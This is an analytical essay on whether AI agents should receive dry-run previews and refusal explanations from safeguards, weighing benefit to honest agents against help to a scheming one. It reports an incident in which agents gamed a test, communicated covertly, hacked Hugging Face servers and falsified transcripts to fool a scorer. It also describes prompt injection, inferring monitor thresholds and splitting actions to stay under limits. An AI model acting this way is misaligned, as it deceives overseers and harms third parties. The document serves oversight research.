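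Wu and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless, but that the agent may make mistakes, go further than the user wanted or follow instructions planted in a file. They also assume that the approver, the snapshots and the container can be trusted. Their threat model doesn't include scheming. No agent or attacker in either benchmark adapts to the approver, and the researchers leave such tests to future work.

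The reductions in harm are therefore evidence about accidents, overreach and planted instructions. A scheming agent should also find it harder to mislead an approver that knows a command's real effects than one that knows only its text, but we can't tell from these tests how much harder. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a scheming agent, because it assumes an adversary who controls the agent and knows the rules. It uses a similar sandbox, but formal rules make the decision.

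## What agents are told when an action is refused

When Caper blocks a command, the agent gets a short reason. A refusal works much like a preview because the agent learns something about the rules without changing anything. Designers of systems that can block an agent therefore have to decide how much to explain. If the agent from the database example asks to delete 1,200 rows and the refusal cites the 1,000-row limit, the agent learns the threshold, just as it would from a dry run.

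An agent can also learn what a safeguard blocks by making a real request, but this is riskier than a dry run. If the agent asks a database to delete rows and wrongly expects a refusal, the rows are deleted. A real request is also more likely to end up in a log that somebody reads. An operator who worries about previews can turn them off, but a safeguard that blocks actions has to refuse some requests, so the operator can only choose what the agent is told about the block (the refusal feedback).

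### From silence to instructions

Suppose the agent now tries to delete the 60 accounts with unpaid invoices. The system could respond in four ways:

- Silence. The accounts stay where they are and the agent gets no answer. It can't tell a refusal from a technical fault, so it may well try again.
- A generic "denied". The agent knows that something blocked the request, but not which accounts caused the problem.
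- A reason, such as a rule against deleting accounts with unpaid invoices. The agent can work out which accounts to leave alone.
- A reason and a next step, such as removing those 60 accounts from the request or asking the billing department about them.

An agent may still be able to detect a refusal that it isn't told about. If it tried to delete accounts, for example, it can look them up and see that they still exist. Vaudenay similarly suspected that an attacker could notice when IPsec discarded a message without replying.

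*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that gives an agent reasons for a refusal and often a next step. The operator writes rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. FORGE records the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and which of them may have influenced which. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against the rules and this record. If a rule forbids the action, FORGE blocks it and returns a structured message.

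One of these messages went to agents that look up drug information from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It gave the blocked web address, stated that the agent lacked authorization, and named the tool for requesting it. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, the agents were also blocked 40 times, but they then obtained approval and reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. The message also told the agent to keep asking until it got approval, so an operator who writes messages like that can't treat persistence after a refusal as a warning sign.

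In another example, a coding agent has added a search function to a web service and tries to publish the change. The new code has a flaw that would let an attacker run their own database commands. FORGE blocks the upload because nobody has scanned the edits, and suggests running the scanner. The agent runs it, the scanner finds the flaw, and the agent repairs the code. Once the code passes the scans, the agent can publish it.

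Explaining this rule carries little risk, because the agent can satisfy it only by doing what the operator wants. FORGE reads the scanner's own output, so the agent can't simply claim that the code passed, and a scan that ran before the latest edits doesn't count. The agent does learn which scanner it has to satisfy, and as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, the rule also misses any flaw that the scanner misses.

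FORGE's privacy rules can require a more delicate explanation. In one scenario, a manager asks an assistant when Alex, an employee, is free, and the assistant's first draft mentions doctor's appointments and a dinner with parents. A language model acting as judge decides that the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, so FORGE blocks it and instructs the assistant to give only days and times. Because this message reveals what the judge is looking for, it could help the assistant word an answer so that the judge might miss a private detail. Palumbo and colleagues reduce the risk by withholding the original records during the revision. The assistant sees only its rejected draft and the explanation, so it can remove private details but can't retrieve more from the records.

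### How much reasons help honest agents

FORGE's results suggest that honest agents cope well with explained refusals. In tests on simulated airline and retail customer service, FORGE blocked at least one action in 199 of 1,968 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked something, agents succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the same combinations without FORGE. But Palumbo and colleagues didn't compare their messages with a bare "denied", so the improvement may come mostly from stopping the wrong action rather than from explaining the refusal.

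Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *MetaPermit*. In their system, a language model answers five fixed questions about each tool call, such as whether its details match the user's request, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob, but Eve, an attacker, has planted a note in the transaction list asking for the money to go to her. If the agent tries to pay Eve, MetaPermit blocks the payment. The full feedback states that the details don't match the request, identifies Eve's account as the problem where possible, and tells the agent to continue only with what the original task needs. The agent can then pay Bob.

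The researchers chose 70 cases with planted instructions in which MetaPermit had refused something. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on each case with three kinds of refusal:

| Refusal | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Task completed after a refusal | Two or more refusals | Later tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full feedback | 60.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% | 56.25% | 4.94 |
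| Generic "denied" | 52.86% | 0.00% | 32.50% | 70.00% | 4.33 |
| Silent | 50.00% | 2.86% | 34.88% | 76.74% | 5.26 |

The first two results columns cover all 70 cases, and the other three cover only the runs with a refusal. The agent completed the most tasks and had the fewest repeated refusals with full feedback, but the differences are small in absolute terms. It completed 42 tasks with full feedback, 37 with a generic refusal and 35 with a silent one. With only one run per case, chance could explain much of the difference. A generic refusal was hardly better than a silent one, so if feedback does help, the benefit probably comes from the explanation.

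The two attacks counted as successful under silent refusals may not have succeeded. In the main experiment, the benchmark's automatic checker counted six successful attacks against MetaPermit with the same model. Ma and colleagues examined those six and found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning, where the model had rejected it.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. LeanGuard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 customer-service tasks. In one version, the agent learned only that the refused call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a plain-language hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

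With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The agents repeated the same call after 22% of refusals, down from 30%. The 2-billion-parameter model's attempts at each refused action fell from about 1.9 to 1.4. Recoveries, in which an agent met the missing requirement and then completed the action, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions. A difference this large would be unlikely if feedback had no effect (p = 0.02).

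The gain in completed tasks is less certain. The success rate rose from 68.9% with bare refusals to 70.9% with feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Without LeanGuard the rate was 72.7%, so feedback may have recovered about half of the loss caused by enforcement. Four of the five models did better with feedback, while the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Feedback can't explain most of that drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks the largest model solved with bare refusals but not with feedback, its run with feedback involved no refusals.

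Sankar and colleagues also had a language model look for breaches of the wider customer-service policy, including parts that LeanGuard didn't enforce. It flagged 5.6% of the conversations with bare refusals and 6.5% of those with feedback. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.30), so there is no clear sign that explaining refusals encouraged agents to break other rules.

In the customer-service tests of both FORGE and LeanGuard, the agents had the written policy from the start, so the feedback disclosed little and mostly reminded them of rules they had overlooked. That is encouraging for operators who want to explain documented rules, but the tests don't show whether revealing a rule the operator had kept private would be worthwhile.

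Giving reasons may also help whoever reads the log, because if honest agents run into fewer refusals, an agent that is refused repeatedly stands out more. The effect is limited because even with full feedback, more than half of the MetaPermit runs with any refusals had at least two. Some refusals also depend on chance. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 tool calls to MetaPermit 20 times each, only 42% of the calls received the same decision every time.

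### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can disclose a fact about protected data even though the agent never reads the data. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, gives the example of an agent that tries to open an employee's salary record. The monitor blocks the attempt, but the agent can infer that the record exists and is protected. A detailed reason may also reveal what kind of sensitive information the record contains. The agent leaks this information if it then mentions it to an outsider.

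Many security tools would miss the leak because they track data passed from one tool to the next, and a blocked call returns no data. The refusals in the salary database of Ann, Ben and Cleo caused a similar problem. Chinaei also cites research in which agents inferred from blocked attempts that a hidden monitor was watching them.

The defence that Chinaei proposes treats a refusal as an event that can influence what the agent does next:

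1. When the monitor blocks an action, it records the attempt and the reason in a graph of the session, alongside the successful calls and their results.
2. It links the refusal to the agent's next tool call. Nobody can see from outside whether the refusal really influenced that call, so the monitor assumes that it might have.
3. Before it allows a call, the monitor traces the links backwards. If they lead to a refusal, it blocks the call.

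The monitor also records every decision in a tamper-evident log. A reviewer can therefore see what an agent tried and failed to do. The txfence and Kinesis logs may not show this for dry runs.

The drawback is that honest agents also correct their calls after a refusal. In the refund example, the agent's next call after the blocked payment to Eve might be the correct payment to Bob. Applied strictly, Chinaei's rule would block that payment too, and would prevent much of the recovery that feedback is meant to allow. An operator could limit the rule to calls that send information outside the company, but many useful corrections also do that. The rule can also miss a leak if the agent makes several unrelated calls first. Chinaei acknowledges both false alarms and missed leaks.

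The evidence for the defence is thin. Chinaei tested it on three hand-built scenarios, only one of which involved a refusal. The defence stopped all three attacks, while a deliberately simple comparison system stopped none. The tests used no live model, and the defence's false alarm rate is unknown.

The adversary in this work is also someone who plants text for the agent to read and wants information sent out. A scheming agent doesn't have to send what it learns anywhere. It can remember which records the operator protects and use that knowledge later in the same task, and a monitor for outgoing messages would not detect this. The record of refusals would still be useful against such an agent, since a reviewer could compare its failed attempts with what its task required.

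A simpler protection is to give the same answer whether a record is missing or off limits. The agent then can't learn from the refusal that the record exists. This resembles OpenSSL's decision to merge two error messages, and it could fail in the same way if one answer arrived sooner than the other. Giving the same answer also makes honest mistakes harder to fix, because an agent that misspelled a name would get the same reply as one that lacked permission.

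Explanations can affect what honest agents do as well as what they know. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that advice attached to refusals made honest agents more likely to complete the refused action, and that removing the advice made them less likely to do so.

### Which explanations are worth giving

An honest agent needs different information depending on what went wrong. Sankar and colleagues sorted LeanGuard's 1,613 policy refusals by the correction they called for, which suggests what a useful message would contain:

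| Correction needed | Refusals | Useful information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use one of the agent's own tools | 534 | Which tools the agent may use |
| Take an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | Which step is missing |
| Change a detail of the request | 252 | Which detail is wrong and what the rule allows |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 | That approval is missing |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 | That nothing remains to be done |
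| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | That the refusal is final |

To correct a refused request, an agent needs information about the task and its documented rules. It wouldn't need to know how suspicious a monitor found the request, how close the request came to the threshold, or which of several monitors objected. For example, a message that a request scored 82 when the limit was 70 mainly describes the safeguard and doesn't identify a missing step or a wrong detail, so it is more useful to a scheming agent than to an honest one.

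The last two rows account for 344 refusals, about a fifth of the total. In these cases an honest agent has no correction to make, so the most helpful message is one that makes it stop. An agent that gets only a generic "denied" can't tell these cases from those where it should correct its request and try again.

Some information belongs in both groups. When MetaPermit identifies Eve's account as the problem, it shows an honest agent which payment to drop and a scheming agent which part of the request led to its detection. FORGE's instruction to leave out the reasons for Alex's absence helps the assistant protect Alex's privacy, but also describes what the judge checks. The reasons Caper's approver gives belong in both groups too, since they come from a model's judgement of a particular command.

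Such an explanation is more dangerous if knowing the rule makes it easier to break. LeanGuard takes customer approval from a trusted record, so an agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that the customer agreed. Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit against an attacker who knew its questions and the rule for allowing a call. The attacker wrote text telling the model which answers to give, but MetaPermit still blocked all 95 malicious calls. This is encouraging, but the calls were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that knew the rule could have chosen a different harmful call that passed.

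A suspicion monitor may also flag an honest agent by mistake, and then a documented rule won't help the agent. The operator could send the full explanation to a person, who can decide whether to allow the action or what to tell the agent. AWS's encoded refusals work similarly. The agent has to wait for the person's decision, which is tolerable only if false alarms are rare.

A system can also offer the agent a permitted request without explaining the rule. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the result. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The researchers ran the search after the conversations had ended, so they don't know how agents would respond to such suggestions.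 An agent that collected enough suggestions could begin to infer the rule.

Neither the LeanGuard experiment nor the MetaPermit one tests the parts of an explanation separately. LeanGuard always sent the broken rule together with a hint, and MetaPermit's full feedback combined the reason, an instruction and sometimes the suspicious detail. A short instruction may therefore provide most of the benefit, with the reason adding little except disclosure, or the reverse may be true. The comparisons of refusal feedback also used agents with no hidden aim, although some had read an attacker's instructions. To find out whether more detailed reasons make a scheming model harder to catch, researchers would have to give the same range of refusals to models with a secret side task, like those in Phuong and colleagues' stealth tests.

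## How OpenAI agents tried to learn how they were scored

The agents in those tests got an explanation only when they happened to break a rule. In July 2026, by contrast, agents at OpenAI spent days trying to learn how a test would score them. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, largely in the hope of finding out.

Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI control. OpenAI gives its own explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which is accompanied by a longer technical report.

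### Tasks without a solution

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to break in. To prove it succeeded, the agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag. The agents were instructed that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

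OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they shared a service for installing software. On July 8, some agents found they could use this service to leave messages for others. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

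### A check that OpenAI never ran

Within hours, the agents had a way to obtain the correct flag for any task without solving it. Most of them didn't think the flag alone was enough. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which describe a second check on whether the agent used the intended weakness. The agents concluded that a language model would read the transcripts of everything they had done and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They expected something much like a monitor, except that it would judge them only after they had finished.

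This belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame". Metagaming means reasoning about how a test or training process works in order to score better, and here it didn't improve the score.

The agents' mistake was reasonable, because they had read the documentation correctly but OpenAI wasn't running the version they had read about. Much of what they did next relied on this mistaken belief. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in its transcript. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on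 the board was aimed at making a flag look honestly earned or hiding that an agent had seen it before.

The agents' understanding of the scorer also seemed incomplete. A model that read full transcripts might well have read their written reasoning too, yet they showed little interest in disguising it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

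### The price of an answer

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Some agents that were close to finishing volunteered to gather evidence for the others. A volunteer risked failing its own task and gained nothing from the result. Most of these attempts failed, but one revealed a small part of how OpenAI ran the scorer.

The agents weighed these risks explicitly. One dropped its experiment shortly before submitting. It was more than 90% confident that its flag was right, and it put the chance that the experiment would spoil its submission at over 10%. Another was reluctant to give up its very large remaining budget but agreed to after others urged it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned.

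These agents sacrificed their own runs to get information. A preview of the score would have let them risk much less, since an agent that sends a dry run usually risks nothing except an entry in a log. If agents will give up a run to learn about a check, they would presumably use a preview that gave them the same information when they had one.

The agents also shared what they learned. The agent that started the main board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a far larger budget. The newer agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. An agent that joined late could start with most of what the others had learned, including their mistake about the scorer.

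A per-agent limit on answers would have done little here, because agents with different tasks pooled their results, as a competitor with several accounts might. Even a shared limit works only if the operator knows which agents can communicate, and OpenAI had meant to prevent these agents from communicating.

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of such communication. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message board activity in late May. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents using an earlier board, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 5 and 6, after an outage, OpenAI took measures that also wiped that board, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realize what the messages meant. Dry runs often leave similar records of agents' behavior.

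### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other attempts at ExploitGym that might show how the scorer worked. On July 11, after one agent found a way to reach private data there, hundreds left other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part, some perhaps only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

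| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60% of them as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records.

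OpenAI instead emphasizes attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. Early press coverage took the same view. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the break-in in July as an attempt to steal the answers to a benchmark.

The evidence fits the investigators' view better. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no intended solution to steal. OpenAI acknowledges that many agents kept working on Hugging Face for days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader. But the two motives are hard to separate. A genuine solution would have satisfied the second check the agents imagined, and a record of someone else's attempt could have contained either a solution or a clue about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classification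 carefully, so the 60% figure is rough.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it. Cotra was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

The break-in damaged Hugging Face's security but gave the agents no useful information about the scorer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

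### Concealment from a scorer

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

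At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The investigators found that agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings, because the false entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The graders and monitors may use different records, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

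According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from people, such as harmless-looking descriptions attached to malicious files on Hugging Face. But the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step.

The incident is a poor example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. These agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. They were more like the overeager agents that break limits to finish a job. Still, they worked hard to deceive what they believed was a monitor, and a scheming agent would need the same kind of information about its monitors.

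The agents' openness would have made them easier to catch. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on this evaluation. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it has the benefit of hindsight, since it tuned its monitoring during the investigation to recognize this kind of behavior.

Models may not always be so open if they discover that someone is reading their reasoning. In *Noticing the Watcher* (2026), models with a secret side task inferred from being blocked that a hidden monitor was reading their reasoning. The most capable became confident of this in up to 19% of episodes, but the models that intended to hide their reasoning failed to do so.

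### Learning about a check without a preview

The agents learned about the scorer from a published paper, public code, their own experiments and each other, not from a dry run or other official preview. The incident is evidence that agents can want information about a check badly enough to take large risks for it. It doesn't show that they would get that information from an ordinary preview, such as a list of rows that a deletion would remove.

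An accurate preview of the score might have prevented the break-in, because an agent that could test its flag would have learned that the flag was sufficient and had little reason to continue. That agent would also have received full marks for a task it hadn't solved, and OpenAI might have overestimated what its models could do. Keeping the agents uncertain about the scorer didn't deter them from cheating in this case, but it delayed their submissions.

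The agents were also working in unusual circumstances, with impossible tasks, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI later found in a test that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

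### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company to cover seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. That scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mention, one of which concerns how the company trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many passages in the report are paraphrases. METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from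 inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Until its third visit, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and during that visit the team learned that agents had falsified parts of their records, which an earlier search had missed. In a final check, the team traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its data, so very little of the communication on the main board is likely to be missing.

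The interpretation of the transcripts is less certain. Most were far too long for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't catch it lying but can't rule that out. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. The number of messages comes largely from simple pattern matching and is fairly reliable, but the figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of their motives depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts.

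## Whether previews help overseers more than a scheming agent

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took large risks to learn about a check that OpenAI wasn't even running. An agent that wanted to get past a real check would probably use a preview if it helped. That doesn't settle whether companies should offer previews, because the worry about them combines four premises:

1. The agent has hidden aims and tries to avoid detection.
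2. Previews tell it something useful for those aims.
3. It couldn't learn the same thing as cheaply elsewhere.
4. Asking costs it little.

If any of these four is false for a particular system, previews add little to the risk of scheming there. Even if all four are true, previews may prevent more harm than they cause.

### Does the agent have hidden aims?

Researchers have little evidence that models scheme of their own accord, and much of it comes from artificial tests. In *SchemeArena*, for example, the agents never used live tools. Another model, GPT-4o, made up the result of each tool call. The models tested, which include o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well over a year old. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for real incidents in public information, but such information rarely settles an agent's motive. One news story the paper cites is about a coding tool that deleted a software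 company's database, which can easily happen without any hidden aim.

Even a small probability of scheming can matter if the damage would be large enough, and a model that tries to avoid detection would leave little evidence. But treating a lack of evidence as a reason for concern would justify precautions against almost anything. It is more useful to assume a rough probability and check how much the conclusion depends on it.

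The premise that an agent serves hidden aims is easier to accept when the agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, because the aims are then the attacker's. So a company that doubts that models scheme may still want to limit what its previews reveal.

### Do previews tell it anything useful?

Most previews show the state of a system and its documented rules. Previews in AWS, Kubernetes and Terraform don't include a monitor's verdict by default. An agent that can already read a table learns little from a list of the rows a deletion would remove.

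However, knowing a rule can be enough to plan around it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and this threshold is public. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, describes how people split larger sums into smaller ones to avoid the report. This practice, called structuring, is one of the suspected crimes that banks report most often. An agent that learned about a 1,000-row approval limit could split a large deletion in the same way.

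Banks keep the $10,000 rule anyway and add filters that make it harder to avoid. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* mentions filters for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and for series of smaller ones, perhaps $3,000 each, totaling $30,000 over 15 days. A company could likewise count the rows an agent deletes over a week. The agent would then gain much less from knowing the limit for a single request.

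A monitor's verdict would be more useful to a scheming agent than a rule would. It might also deter the agent from attempting a transfer that it learns the monitor would stop. But if the monitor would have stopped the transfer anyway, the company gains nothing from deterrence and loses the chance to catch the agent trying. Deterrence is more valuable when a monitor only flags actions for later review, because the transfer would otherwise have gone through.

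### Could it learn the same thing elsewhere?

Documentation and source code already describe many safeguards. AWS publishes its error codes, anyone can read the Kubernetes source code, and a coding agent may have access to the repository that holds its company's policies. The agents in the July incident learned about their supposed scorer from a research paper and public code.

A scheming agent might also get information from research on controlling AI. Stenseke (2025), in *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, argues that a misaligned superintelligent AI could use public work on the control problem to counter that work. Stenseke considers this a reason for people who worry about the problem not to talk about it, but finds it inconclusive whether they should adopt that policy. Redwood Research's *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control* raises the possibility that a model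 could learn about oversight from repeated contact with it, through training during the model's use.

Turning off previews would leave all of these sources in place. But documentation describes how a system is supposed to work, while an accurate preview shows how a particular copy of it works now, and that difference misled the July agents.

The premise is therefore most plausible for local facts that aren't recorded anywhere the agent can read, such as a policy check that an administrator added to a Kubernetes cluster or a monitor threshold chosen after a few trials. It is least plausible for a rule in a configuration file that the agent opens every day. Operators can check which case applies by comparing what a preview returns with what the agent's account can already read. If the two are the same, hiding the preview mostly inconveniences honest agents.

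### Kerckhoffs's principle

If a safeguard stops working once an agent understands it, the fault may lie with the safeguard rather than the preview. Cryptographers have held a similar view since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher shouldn't depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and it is short and easy to replace.

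Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI researchers can learn from this history. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to work out how the system operates. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can give designers a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding flaws the designers missed.

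Permissions are a good example of a safeguard that doesn't need secrecy. An agent that learns from a dry run that it can't delete a table still can't delete it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that limits of this kind constrain mistaken and malicious instructions alike, even when a reviewer hasn't recognized the danger. It recommends testing them in both directions:

- With its ordinary account, the agent attempts a forbidden change, and the system that enforces the rule must refuse it.
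- With an account that has extra rights, it attempts the one action those rights are for, which must succeed, and related destructive actions, which must fail.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that a backup may disappear along with the original data if the same account controls both.

Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to a monitor that judges how suspicious an action is. Such a monitor has to let most actions through, and an agent that knows the threshold can try to stay below it. The threshold may therefore need to stay secret like a key, rather than be public like a design. US tax law treats the selection of returns for audit in roughly this way. The rules on what taxpayers owe are public, but under the U.S. Code (2021), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't have to disclose its selection standards if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously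 impair enforcement. The IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an internal email about a request for evidence, applies this to the DIF score, which flags returns for audit.

Hall and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the metrics that developers use to train and restrict AI systems. Once people know that a metric affects important decisions, they start to game it, and it becomes a worse measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because its details are public. They still see important benefits in disclosing metrics, since an analysis without them is likely to be seriously incomplete.

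A suspicion threshold is much easier to guess than an encryption key, though. A threshold between 0 and 100 has about a hundred possible values, compared with about 3.4 × 10^38 for a 128-bit key. A rough guess at the threshold is also nearly as useful as the exact number, while coming close to the right key doesn't help an attacker.

Operators have good reason not to publish their monitors' thresholds, but they should expect agents to find out roughly what those thresholds are. A cautious way to apply Kerckhoffs's principle is to test a monitor against an agent that already knows the monitor's threshold, much as Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit, and to treat secrecy as extra protection. If a monitor is only acceptable while its threshold stays secret, hiding the verdict in previews won't protect it for long.

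### Does asking cost it anything?

If previews are logged, an agent's repeated previews can become evidence against it. An agent that previews many deletions of different sizes and then makes one just below the approval limit hasn't exceeded the limit, but a reviewer would have reason to ask what it was doing. Similarly, a series of bank deposits can be illegal even if none exceeds $10,000, because splitting deposits to avoid the reporting requirement is itself a crime.

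One model has already been caught because it was persistent. AISI accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model tried so hard to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information.

A dry run is much less conspicuous than an attempted break-in, and a log is a risk to the agent only if someone reads it and acts on it. Some systems don't log dry runs by default.

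Even a reviewer who reads everything may not be able to tell what a pattern means. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday. Examiners shouldn't assume this is structuring until the bank has looked at the account's history and other information about the customer. Similarly, an agent that previews a deletion three times may be studying the approval limit or correcting a mistake. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and still warns that it may miss some cases.

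Asking is therefore risky for an agent that needs many answers, but not for one that needs a single answer.

### An illustration of the balance

The following calculation shows one way to weigh the benefit of previews against the risk. It measures all damage in units of one ordinary harm, such as an accidentally deleted folder.

On the SABER tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. That is 13 percentage points, or 0.13 ordinary harms prevented per task. Suppose that the agent is scheming in one task out of 1,000, a probability of 0.001, and that previews raise its chance of success by 0.1. If a successful scheme does damage D, previews add 0.001 × 0.1 × D of expected damage per task. The two sides balance when:

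0.0001 × D = 0.13, so D = 1,300

Previews would be worthwhile unless a successful scheme did more than 1,300 times as much damage as an ordinary harm. If an ordinary harm cost $1,000 to repair, previews would break even when a successful scheme cost $1.3 million.

Only the 13 points come from an experiment, and the other inputs are invented. Nobody has measured how often agents scheme in ordinary work or how much previews would help them. The result changes in proportion to each input, so if scheming were ten times less likely, the break-even point would rise to 13,000 ordinary harms.

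The 13-point reduction also overstates the benefit of previews in everyday use, because Hu and colleagues designed SABER's tasks to be dangerous. If only one task in 100 were that dangerous and the rest were safe, previews would prevent 0.0013 harms per task. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even point would fall to 13 ordinary harms, or $13,000. For a company whose agents do mostly safe work, even a small risk of scheming could then outweigh the benefit.

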